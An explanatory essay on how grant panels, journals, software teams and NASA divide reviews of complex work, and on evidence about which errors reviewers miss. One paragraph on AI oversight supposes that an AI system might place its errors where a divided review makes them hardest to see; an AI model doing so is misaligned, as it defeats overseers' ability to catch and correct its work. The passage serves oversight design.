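# How institutions divide the review of work too complex for one reviewer

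## What it means to divide a review, and how four institutions do it

In a divided review, nobody expects a single reviewer to examine everything. Grant agencies, scientific journals, software teams and engineering organisations all divide reviews, because much of the work they review is too long for one person to read or draws on more fields than one person knows. They differ a good deal in how they split the work and who combines the findings, and those choices affect which errors reviewers find.

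The critical design review of the Space Launch System, the rocket NASA developed to carry astronauts beyond Earth orbit, was too large for one reviewer. A critical design review is the last full look at a design before large-scale manufacture. By NASA's account, this one took eleven weeks in 2015, and thirteen teams of senior engineers and other experts went through more than 1,000 documents and over 150 gigabytes of data. One person working five days a week would have had to finish about eighteen documents a day, with no time to go back to any of them. Taking several years instead would not have been practical, since full-scale fabrication was due to follow. The review also covered more fields than any one person knows. Preston Jones, then deputy director of engineering at the centre that manages the rocket, said in another NASA article that it needed experts in everything from avionics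 and flight software to ground transportation and plans for testing the integrated system.

David Parnas and David Weiss, who worked on aircraft software at the US Naval Research Laboratory, thought that most design reviews roughly amounted to handing everything to a large group, and that this worked badly. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes a conventional review in which reviewers receive a mass of documentation three or four weeks ahead. They read what they can, which is often very little, then sit through a presentation by the designers and join a round-table discussion. If the group as a whole is responsible, everyone may try to look at everything, and no part of the design gets examined closely. Specialists in one aspect face questions about all the others, and anyone who feels unsure can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet. If NASA's thirteen teams had all leafed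 through the same 1,000 documents, the review would have taken a great deal of labour without ensuring that anyone read any particular document closely.

### Five ways to divide the work

An organisation can split a review along any of these lines:

- By part: each reviewer takes a piece of the work, such as a file, a chapter or a subsystem. NASA held separate critical design reviews for the rocket's core stage, boosters and engines.
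- By kind of error: each reviewer searches for one sort of mistake. In Parnas and Weiss's own method, one reviewer asks whether the assumptions about a device would still hold for its likely replacement, while another compares those assumptions with the functions the software offers.
- By criterion: reviewers judge separate qualities of the whole work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, divides the merit of most research proposals into importance, rigour and feasibility, and expertise and resources, according to NIAID's *Review Criteria SOP*, a procedure document from one of its institutes.
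- By repetition: several reviewers judge the same work. At least three people write a critique of each NIH application.
- By stage: reviews follow one another as the work matures. The 2015 review was the last of four that examined the rocket's concept and design, and NASA planned a design certification and a flight readiness review after it.

Real reviews mix these freely. Errors and criteria are also easy to confuse, since "rigour" sounds like the absence of mistakes. A reviewer can point to each error, for example by listing ambiguous sentences, but judging a criterion such as feasibility means giving an opinion on the whole proposal. Dividing a review by criterion divides the labour only when different people take different criteria, because one person who scores them all still has to read everything.

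Repetition doesn't reduce the amount of reading either. It gives a second chance to catch an error that the first reviewer missed, but this helps little if reviewers tend to miss the same errors, a problem known as correlated misses.

### Local and cross-part errors

Parnas and Weiss mention a design in which two statements rest on different assumptions about the direction in which an angle is measured. Suppose that in an aircraft design, angles are measured clockwise in the navigation chapter and anticlockwise in the steering chapter. Each chapter is consistent and sensible by itself, but an aircraft built from both will turn the wrong way. This is a cross-part error, which a reader can find only by comparing two or more parts. A local error is visible in a single part, as it would be if the steering chapter gave a quarter turn as 80 degrees.

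Software researchers call cross-part defects "delocalized". Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* defines the term slightly more loosely, to also include defects that a reviewer could find in one place but would find much more easily by combining knowledge of several. In their experiment with 50 participants, mostly professional developers, working memory capacity was moderately associated with finding delocalized defects and had almost no association with finding other kinds.

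Whether an error counts as local depends on how the organiser divides the review. If the organiser gives one reviewer the navigation and steering chapters as a single part, the mismatched angles become a local error, though perhaps still a hard one to notice.

Now put some numbers on the example. The two chapters contain five errors, four of them local and the fifth the mismatch between the angles. Two reviewers take a chapter each and together report four problems. Three are real. The fourth is a correct formula that one of them misread, which makes it a false alarm, a reported error that is not an error. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewers report:

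detection rate = real errors reported ÷ errors present = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

The detection rate is 3 out of 4 for local errors and 0 out of 1 for cross-part errors. Reading each chapter more carefully could raise the local rate to 100% without catching the cross-part error. The overall rate would then look good at 80%, but the remaining error would still make the aircraft turn the wrong way.

Baum and colleagues call the detection rate "effectiveness" and the number of defects found per hour of review "efficiency". Calculating effectiveness requires knowing how many defects there were before the review. Nobody knows this in ordinary practice, so experimenters often insert defects on purpose.

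### How the four institutions proceed

At the NIH, a staff scientist called the scientific review officer recruits a panel, mostly of scientists from outside government, and assigns the applications to its members, according to *Peer Review Process*, a guide from the National Institute of Mental Health. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the scoring. At least three members write critiques of an application and score it from 1 to 9. The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half, and then every member scores each discussed application, including members who were not assigned to read it. The average becomes the final score. According to *First-Level Peer Review*, an archived guide for applicants, probably only two people read an application carefully, and the others skim it during a discussion of ten to fifteen minutes. With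 more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) now limits discussion in most meetings to 30–35% of applications. The review officer summarises the results, an advisory council makes a second recommendation, and the director of the institute decides what to fund.

A journal manuscript goes first to an editor, who can reject it without outside review. Otherwise, the editor typically sends it to two or three outside researchers, or more if the paper is complex and multidisciplinary. *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, the publisher Springer Nature's account of the process, describes editors choosing reviewers who can assess different aspects, including the methods and the conclusions. The reviewers repeat each other's work but also divide some of it by expertise, since each receives the manuscript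 and the editor relies on the statistician to examine the statistics closely. They usually write separately and do not meet. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a set of recommendations from medical journal editors, encourages editors to share the comments among a paper's reviewers, and to examine research protocols and statistical plans as part of the review. The editor combines the reports and decides whether to publish. Under the Royal Society's *Peer review, editorial standards and processes*, for instance, that decision is final.

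Code review began as a formal meeting. In the inspection that Michael Fagan developed at IBM and published in 1976, a small team with a trained moderator receives a piece of design or code in advance. The members study it alone, then meet and go through it while one of them paraphrases it aloud. They record errors and leave the repairs to the author. The moderator later checks the repairs and decides whether the team needs to inspect the work again. Baum and colleagues recount that industry has since moved to reviewing individual changes. A programmer proposes a set of edits to the shared code, one or more colleagues read the edits on screen and comment, the programmer revises, and someone with authority approves the result. Often there is no meeting, and nobody has the separate job of combining the findings, because the author deals with the comments as they arrive. This process is quick,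 but it limits the review to the change itself, so the reviewer may not see an error that arises between a new line and an untouched file.

In the NASA review, the thirteen teams examined the documents for the rocket programme, which then submitted its work to a Standing Review Board, a group of independent experts, for a separate assessment. The results went up through a management council at the responsible centre to headquarters. Under NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), such a board only advises, and cannot make decisions for a project or impose requirements on it. An official called the Decision Authority determines whether the project moves to its next phase. The board's findings are still awkward to ignore, because responses to reviews are documented. Under the NASA practice note *Critical Design Review (1995)*, a review board reports to the responsible manager, the manager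 explains in writing how the project will deal with the findings, and the authority that convened the board has to approve those answers. NASA's software engineering handbook also requires responses to the requests and discrepancies from one review before the next can start.

### Finding errors and ranking merit

Code reviewers and design boards produce findings that somebody has to fix or answer. A grant panel produces a score, and its critiques help explain it. Evidence about one kind of review therefore does not fully apply to the other.

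Parnas and Weiss hold that every design review exists to find errors and fails if it misses them. A grant panel could catch every error and still fail, by choosing a flawless but trivial project over an important one with a fixable weakness. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a synthesis that draws on 52 published experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies, describes scientific reviewers as making predictions. They judge plausibility, rigour and coherence from indirect signs, without repeating the study or reanalysing the data to verify the results. Some of what they must judge, such as long-run impact, has not happened yet.

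If two programmers disagree about whether code has a bug, one of them is wrong, but two scientists who disagree about a proposal's promise may both be reasoning well from different expertise. Boudreau argues that such disagreement is to be expected even in a well-run system. Nobody can compute a detection rate for promise, because there is no list of right answers to check reviewers' judgments against.

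The two jobs do overlap. Panels tend to end a discussion early once members agree on a fatal flaw. The examples in *First-Level Peer Review* include a factual inaccuracy and a failure to recognise a key paper. Boudreau also concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at ranking the better ones. The NIH seems to have reached a similar view of its own scores. In August 2026 it described them as having "imperfect discriminative ability" and proposed to report three broad categories instead.

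Filtering is the closer of the two to error detection, so Boudreau's conclusion is mildly encouraging for using panels as a model, though the evidence is indirect. A new scoring form might bring panel members' scores closer together while they kept missing the same flaws, and a study that measured only agreement would count this as an improvement. Journals fall in between, since editors want to know both whether a paper is sound and whether it matters, but their reviewers, too, mostly don't check the results directly.

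### Why designers of AI oversight care

Developers train and check AI systems partly by having people judge what the systems produce. This fails when the judges cannot tell good work from bad, as when a system writes a program too large to read in the time available or a proof in a field the judges do not know. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, often with help from AI, judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Some of these methods break the work into pieces small enough to check and then combine the verdicts, which is a divided review with machines among the reviewers. Their designers have to decide where to divide the work, how many reviewers should see the same piece and who looks at the whole, and older institutions have decades of experience with the results of such decisions. The analogy is imperfect, partly because several copies of one AI model may share more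 blind spots than several colleagues would. Overseers of AI also have to consider that a system might put its errors where the division of the review makes them hardest to see, whereas most engineers are not trying to hide errors from a review board.

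## Measuring how many errors reviewers find and miss

An organisation deciding whether to divide a review by chapter or by kind of error needs to know how many errors each arrangement misses. Reviewers' reports list only the errors they found, so experimenters use two methods to learn about the ones they missed. They insert errors themselves and count how many the reviewers report, or they have several people review the same work separately and estimate the number missed from how much their findings overlap.

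### Inserting errors on purpose

In 1994 three editors of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and a colleague sent their reviewers a paper about a clinical trial that never took place. The paper claimed that intravenous propranolol, a heart drug, eased migraine pain, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. In one error, the supposed investigators chose each day's treatment by flipping a coin at midnight, so whoever flipped it knew what every patient arriving that day would get. Of the 262 reviewers who received the paper, 203 returned a review. The team, led by Baxt, reported in 1998 that these reviewers had missed 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones, according to Boudreau.

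*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) describes a similar experiment at the BMJ, a general medical journal, to test whether a change of procedure would help. The researchers took a paper the journal had already accepted and added eight weaknesses, including inconsistent statistics and an incomplete description of how the study randomised its participants. They randomly assigned 420 reviewers to five groups, which differed in whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and the differences were not statistically significant. Boudreau points out that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect because each group produced only a few dozen reports.

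The largest of these experiments also took place at the BMJ. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed the work of 607 reviewers who were each sent the same three papers over several months. Every paper had nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

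Between the first paper and the second, one group of these reviewers attended a full-day training workshop, another worked through a training package at home, and a third had no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the trial's original report, found that the trained groups caught an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors on the second paper, against 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start. Training of this length doesn't seem to solve the problem of missed errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality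 of reviewers' reports, although results varied considerably between trials.

At two journals, across five papers, the average reviewer reported between a fifth and a third of the errors that the experimenters had planted. Individual reviewers varied a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on scientific publishing, quotes a standard deviation of 1.9 around the mean of 2.58 major errors for the first of the three BMJ papers. A fair number of reviewers must have reported one major error or none, while others reported five or more.

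### Which errors reviewers catch

In all three papers that Schroter and colleagues used, reviewers caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial allots people to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it. Reviewers probably caught it most often because anyone who has learned to appraise trials knows to check the randomisation. They did badly on errors about the study's context, and the researchers single out these errors when they warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors.

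Contradictions between one statement and another may be harder still to find. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, which summarises a journal editorial, mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Readers are not appointed reviewers and may not have been looking for mistakes, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the others. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* defined discrepancies as mathematically or logically contradictory statements, and counted 131 of them in 50 unretracted trial reports and 348 in 50 retracted ones. Some were arithmetical slips that a reader might spot in a single table. A reader could find others only by comparing two passages, as with the clockwise and anticlockwise angles in the aircraft design.

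An experiment that plants mostly local errors could therefore make a way of dividing the work look much safer than it is. Experiments that compare divisions should plant both local and cross-part errors and report a separate detection rate for each.

A paper's conclusion also affects how many errors reviewers find in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that showed no difference. The gap was larger in an experiment Mahoney published in 1977, where about 31% of the referees who read a version with positive results noticed a deliberate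 internal contradiction, compared with 71% of those who read negative results. Boudreau treats Mahoney's experiment as a precursor more than a precise estimate, because its 67 reviews were spread over five versions of the paper.

A fair comparison of two ways of organising a review needs both teams to review the same document. If one team gets a paper whose conclusion it welcomes and the other gets one whose conclusion it doubts, any difference in the errors they find may come from those attitudes rather than from how they divided the work.

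### What the counts leave out

Experimenters score only what reviewers write down, so a reviewer who notices a misspelled drug name but decides it isn't worth mentioning counts as having missed it. Boudreau therefore suggests reading Baxt's figures as a lower bound on what the reviewers detected.

Reviewers also have a reason to stop once they have found enough flaws to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, probably the one by Godlee and colleagues. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more, which they never requested. She thinks many others would have done the same, writing a paragraph to "hole the paper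 below the waterline" before going back to their day jobs. If so, a reviewer could score three out of eight and still have done everything an editor needed.

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge in their 2004 report that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had decided to reject a paper. This can't explain all the missed errors, because their 2008 analysis shows that reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. Those who did not reject had no obvious reason to stop looking, yet fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation. Some may have seen the flaw and thought it tolerable, but it seems more likely that most of them missed it.

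The choice of reviewers may also have lowered the scores. Baxt's team sent a paper on migraine to nearly everyone on the journal's list, whereas an editor would normally pick people who knew the subject. Schroter and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using trials of medical records and communication, which concern every branch of health care. Their reviewers still found only about three of nine major errors.

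Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, so tests that use them can overstate how many errors reviewers find. Software researchers have made this complaint since at least the 1980s. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, report the view of Musa and colleagues that people struggle to invent defects resembling natural ones, and that the invented ones are much easier to spot. One remedy is to reuse real mistakes. For the documents that Briand and colleagues studied, the experimenters took defects that had come up during writing or later stages of development and put them back in before the inspection.

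Counting planted errors also does not measure false alarms. A reviewer who objects to every second sentence will find many of the planted errors, but will also flag many things that are correct. A fair test of two arrangements would count these mistaken objections and ask reviewers to keep listing problems after they had decided to reject.

### Rejecting bad work without finding its errors

Only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviewers, about 7%, recommended accepting the fake paper. Boudreau interprets this to mean that the journal's reviewers did their job, even though they did not list most of the errors. If an editor picked three of these reviewers at random and they judged independently, the chance that most of them would favour acceptance would be roughly 1.5%.

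Boudreau argues that peer review works better as a filter than as a ranking, and that many studies showing disagreement between reviewers used work that was already good. In one exercise modelled on NIH panels, agreement between individual reviewers was close to zero, but all the proposals were of high quality. When researchers had a wider range of proposals to the US National Science Foundation reviewed a second time, the two sets of ratings correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Disagreement clustered around the funding line, and reviewers mostly agreed about which proposals fell well below it. Boudreau attributes this pattern to weak work violating standards that everyone in a field shares, while judging the best work takes specialised knowledge that few reviewers have and that varies between them.

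Boudreau concludes from this evidence that peer review functions under tight constraints, and rejects the common charge that it is broken. The evidence on disagreement supports that view fairly well. The experiments with planted errors support it less, because nobody gave Baxt's reviewers a sound version of the same paper. If they would seldom have recommended accepting a sound paper either, a 7% acceptance rate shows little about their ability to recognise bad ones. Boudreau acknowledges this problem by suggesting that the team could have varied the number of errors and measured how the rejection rate changed. Reviewers who don't recommend acceptance may also be asking only for revisions. On the second of the BMJ papers, 24% of the untrained group did not recommend rejection, although Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate response to such a poor paper.

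The same difficulty affects an experiment that Boudreau counts as further support. Cobey and colleagues sent several hundred biomedical journals a paper that *Nature* had already published. Of the 308 that responded, 94.5% rejected it and four accepted it. But journals might have rejected the paper for many reasons, and Cobey's team drew the opposite lesson, that journals may lack adequate safeguards against duplicates. The journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a badly flawed cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it. Boudreau attributes such failures mostly to fringe outlets, which is reasonable, but it means that review filters out bad papers only where editors want it to.

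There is also a simple reason why these papers were easy to reject. They were full of errors, and a reviewer needs to find only one or two serious ones to turn a paper down. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any given major error, and that noticing one makes no difference to the chance of noticing another. The chance of noticing at least one of nine is then

1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%

If the paper has a single major error, the chance of finding it is 30%. A reviewer of the same ability would seem very good at screening out flawed papers in the experiments, but poor at it when a careful paper has one hidden mistake. A rocket design that reaches its critical design review is more like the careful paper. Its reviewers also can't just reject it, because the engineers need to know what to repair. In such reviews, the share of errors found matters much more than the final recommendation.

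### Estimating missed errors from the overlap

Inserting errors works in an experiment but is awkward in a real document that people are about to build from. An alternative is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake. Software researchers brought the method to inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

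In a review, the errors are the fish and each reviewer is one catch. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same document without consulting each other. A finds 12 errors, B finds 10, and 6 errors appear on both lists. B has found 6 of A's 12 errors, which suggests that B finds about half of whatever is there. If B's 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20:

estimated errors = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

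Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors. The estimated total of 20 implies that 4 remain and that the pair's detection rate is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. This method doesn't require knowing the true number of errors beforehand. A false alarm on only one list would raise the estimate, so someone has to check the findings first. Someone also has to decide when differently worded comments describe the same error.

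The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently, so A finding an error doesn't change B's chance of finding it. Real errors differ in difficulty, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If the document actually contains 30 errors, and 10 of them concern radio interference, which neither reviewer knows anything about, both will miss those 10. Their lists will be the same as before, so the formula will still give 20, and they will believe that 4 errors remain when the real number is 14.

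With 30 errors present, A's detection rate is 12 ÷ 30 = 40% and B's is 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. Independent reviewers with those rates would share about 30 × 0.40 × 0.33 errors, or about 4. A and B share 6 because both tend to find the easy errors and miss the others. The formula divides by the overlap, so a larger overlap lowers the estimate. When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, their overlap is larger and the estimate makes their review look more complete than it is.

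Briand and colleagues checked how serious this is in practice, using inspections of requirements documents, which set out what software must do, by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors from these records and compared the estimates with the true number of defects. They tried simple versions of the method and more elaborate ones that allow for some defects being harder to find or some inspectors being better at finding them.

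Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met the researchers' standard of a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme estimates. With three inspectors, the estimate from one of the steadier versions was typically 27% below the true number. Some other versions were closer on average but occasionally far too high, and with two inspectors one estimate was about four times the true number. For teams of four or more, the researchers recommended a version that allows for differences in how hard the defects are to find.

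In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried to correct the bias by grouping errors by how many inspectors had found them and making a separate estimate for each group. They tested this on a text with grammar and spelling mistakes. According to Briand and colleagues, one way of grouping the errors brought the estimates closer but still too low, while another made them too high. Underestimates are generally more dangerous, since a team that believes only a few defects remain will stop looking.

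A typical journal paper or code change gets fewer than four inspectors, so the example with A and B shows how the arithmetic works but is a poor basis for deciding that a document is safe. Asking inspectors to guess what share of the defects they found may work nearly as well. Briand and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the median guess was neither too high nor too low. They still wanted an objective check alongside such guesses, because nobody else can see how an inspector arrived at one.

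Dividing the work causes a further problem for capture-recapture. If A looks for ambiguous wording and B looks for wrong calculations, they will share few findings even when both have been thorough. If A finds twelve errors and B finds ten, with only two in common, the estimated total is 60. If they read different chapters, they share no findings and the formula divides by zero. An organiser who splits a document by chapter could still give one chapter to four or more people and use the overlap in their findings to judge how thorough the reading has been. This would give some idea of how many local errors remain in that chapter, but not of how many contradictions exist between it and chapters those people didn't read.

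## Dividing the work into parts

The most common way to divide a review is to give each reviewer a piece of the work small enough to read closely. A reviewer with less to read should miss fewer errors within that piece, but everyone may miss a contradiction between two pieces, like the one between the navigation and steering chapters. Large software projects routinely face this trade-off, and researchers have tested parts of it by planting defects in code.

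### How Google divides code review

Programmers at Google work in a shared codebase arranged as a tree of directories, and almost every change to it needs three approvals before it goes in. Google describes them in a book about its engineering practices:

- Another engineer, often a teammate, confirms that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it.
- An owner of the directory agrees that the code belongs there.
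- Someone with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows Google's conventions for that language.

One person usually gives all three of the approvals Google requires for a code change. An author who owns the directory and holds the language qualification needs only the first approval, for correctness, from somebody else. When different people give the approvals, a teammate normally checks first that the code is correct. The owner then considers whether it will be hard to maintain, without studying every line. Most changes therefore get one close reading. Google says further reviewers add little, but gives no detection rates to support this.

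One reviewer can cope only if changes are small, and Google's book suggests a limit of about 200 lines. *Small CLs*, Google's guide for programmers (a "CL" is a change), says 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too many. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone.

Authors therefore have to split a big project into smaller changes. In the guide's example, a calculator app needs multiplication and division, and each feature requires work in four layers: the button, the entry point that receives the request, the service that does the calculation, and the data model underneath. The author can split the work by layer or by feature, or do both to get eight small changes. Authors can also group files by who needs to review them. Under the guide, they should separate refactoring,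 which restructures code without changing what it does, from new features and bug fixes, but keep tests with the code they test.

Some edits, such as renaming a widely used function, touch the whole codebase. Google's *Large-Scale Changes* explains that the company stopped making such edits all at once because, as the codebase grew, it became too hard to run all the affected tests and keep every file up to date. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, has a similar process for edits that go out as tens, hundreds or thousands of separate changes. Under its *Chrome Large Scale Changes*, a central group first reviews the plan. The group mostly checks that the author has written proper documentation, since the engineers who receive the individual changes may know nothing about the larger edit.

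Projects also have to keep their lists of owners current. Under Chromium's *Code Reviews*, the project regularly removes owners who have contributed nothing for several quarters, so that changes don't wait for them.

Google admits that a series of small changes can be easy to understand individually but hard to understand as a whole, and it generally requires a separate design review for new projects. It also says that it values code review more for making code understandable to other engineers later than for ensuring correctness. Google's long use of this system is good evidence that it is workable at a very large scale, but not that reviewers find most of the errors.

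### Small changes and large ones

Baum and colleagues tested how the size of a code change affects its review. Each of the 50 developers who finished the experiment reviewed one small change and then two large ones, all from the text editor jEdit. In the small change, they saw 31 lines in two files, with three defects. In the large ones, they saw 490 and 233 lines, in seven files each, with nine and ten defects. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. They found 15.7 defects an hour in the small change and 9.5 in the large ones.

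These averages mix easy defects with hard ones, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers found a single kind of defect. In the small change, a function that moved a table column took the old position followed by the new one, but the code that called it passed them in reverse order. This is a cross-part error because each piece of code looks sensible alone. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76%) found it. The 490-line change contained two swaps of the same kind. Of the 25 reviewers who saw that change as their first large one, 9 (36%) found the first swap.

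The researchers expressed the size of this effect as Cohen's g, which considers only the reviewers who found one swap and missed the other. Among the 25, nine found both swaps and six found neither. The other ten all found the swap in the small change and missed the one in the large change:

g = 10 ÷ 10 − 0.5 = 0.5

This is the highest value g can take. In the three other comparisons, which used the second swap or reviewers who saw the large change last, g was between 0.41 and 0.5. All of these are large effects by the usual convention.

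The averages that Baum and colleagues report also allow a rough calculation of the detection rate for each type of error:

| Change | Local errors found | Cross-part errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 31 lines | 50% | 76% |
| Large, 233 lines | 41% | 21% |
| Large, 490 lines | 35% | 35% |

Reviewers' ability to find cross-part errors seems to have fallen far more with size than their ability to find local ones. The comparison is crude, because the small change contained only one cross-part error and the defects differed in difficulty, but the result is plausible. In a long document, contradictory statements are likely to be further apart, and the reader has more to remember in between.

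The link between working memory and finding cross-part errors supports the same conclusion, though it is not strong. Forty-five of the participants took a test in which they memorised letters while doing sums. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the test scores with the number of defects each person found. Roughly, tau is the chance that, of two reviewers picked at random, the one with the better memory found more defects, minus the chance that this person found fewer. It was 0.24 for cross-part errors and −0.01 for local ones. Time spent on the reviews was more strongly linked to finding cross-part errors, at 0.44, so an organiser would probably gain more by giving reviewers enough time than by testing their memories.

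Baum and colleagues could not tell why reviewers did worse on the large changes. The data showed no reliable sign that reviewers with weaker memories lost the most, as they should have if the amount to remember had overwhelmed them. Reviewers may have put in less effort per line. Fatigue could also explain the result, since the small change always came first, but the effect was about the same in the first and second large reviews.

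The small change was also a separate, simpler piece of work, not part of a large one. The experiment therefore shows that small changes are easier to review, but not that reviewers would find more errors in a large change if they reviewed it in parts.

### Splitting the same change in two

Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested that second possibility in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. They recruited 12 professional developers and 16 students to review a change to a small arcade game. The change had about 100 lines across seven files, including three defects the researchers had planted. It gave one of the game's enemies its artificial intelligence and, separately, refactored a method that all the enemies used. Half of the participants received the work as a single change, and the others received it as two changes, one for each purpose.

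Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more defects. The 14 people who reviewed the combined change found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and the 14 who reviewed the split version found 17. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Both groups understood the purpose of the edits equally well and took about the same time, averaging roughly 14 minutes for the combined change and 13 for the split one.

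False alarms fell from six to one. The researchers measured this effect with Cliff's delta, which compares every reviewer in one group with every reviewer in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the reviewer with the combined change raised more false alarms, minus the share in which that reviewer raised fewer. The result was 0.36, a medium effect. It was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for that, and a difference of five comments is weak evidence.

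Still, screen recordings suggest how splitting a change might reduce false alarms. Reviewers of the split version more often opened related files to see how the rest of the game used the code they were reviewing. One reviewer of the combined change wrongly objected that only one class used a certain method. Looking at the other classes that used it would have prevented the false alarm.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. At 100 lines, di Biase's combined change was already within Google's limit, so splitting it could make the review only a little easier. Reviewers given the split version also had to read just as much in total, and with 14 reviewers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. It therefore doesn't show that splitting a 1,000-line change has no effect on the defects found, but Baum's figures don't guarantee that cutting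 such a change into 31-line pieces will raise the detection rate to 59%.

### The file that comes last

Reviewers also divide their attention unevenly within one piece. Popular review tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 proposed changes from 138 open-source projects and found that files lower in the list received fewer comments. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but it held when they allowed for the number of lines edited and people commenting, and whether the file was a test. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, found an even weaker correlation (−0.12) in reviews of a commercial programming tool.

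Files late in the alphabet might just have fewer problems, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 106 people a change with five files of similar length, around 250 lines in total. The first file contained one defect and the last contained another, unrelated one. For about half the participants, the researchers swapped these two files.

One of the defects concerned a discount. A comment in the code promised 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people found the defect, and when it came last, 18 of 50 did. The researchers describe this as 64% lower odds. Odds are the number who found the defect divided by the number who missed it:

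odds when first = 34 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.55
odds when last = 18 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.56
0.56 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.36, which is 64% lower

This is a drop in the detection rate from 61% to 36%, which is still large for a file only four places further down.

Position made no clear difference for the other defect, a missing "break" instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. When it came first, 52% of people found it, compared with 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that programmers recognise a missing "break" on sight, whereas to find the discount error they must read the comment, understand the code and compare the two. Familiarity may also explain why the medical reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. If so, tired readers will mostly miss the mistakes that take thought to find.

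Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet more than 70% said that a file's position had not affected their chances of finding the defects. Because most reviewers believe they already take equal care over every file, telling them to do so may achieve little.

It is harder to say how many bugs this lets through in practice. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 changes in 182 projects and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, a very small difference. The measure is rough, because they identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' descriptions of their changes.

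Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a change cut the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%, so going from two files to ten would roughly halve those odds. But later bug fixes were most common after changes of two or three files, at over 60%. The rate fell to 35% for changes of ten files, then rose to more than 59% for the largest. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, but small changes may also be quick repairs to troublesome code that was going to need more repairs anyway. They warn against treating ten files as a target.

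If position matters, a better order than alphabetical might help. Baum and colleagues had proposed that review tools should place related pieces of code as close together as possible and, where possible, show information before the reader needs it. Their experiment compared orders that followed these principles with orders that violated them. When both orders kept each file in one piece, the 18 reviewers who tried them found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the order that followed the principles and 5.5 with the other. The gain looks worthwhile, but with so few reviewers it was not statistically significant. In a second comparison, where the order could split files, the median favoured the order that followed the principles, but the mean slightly favoured the other.

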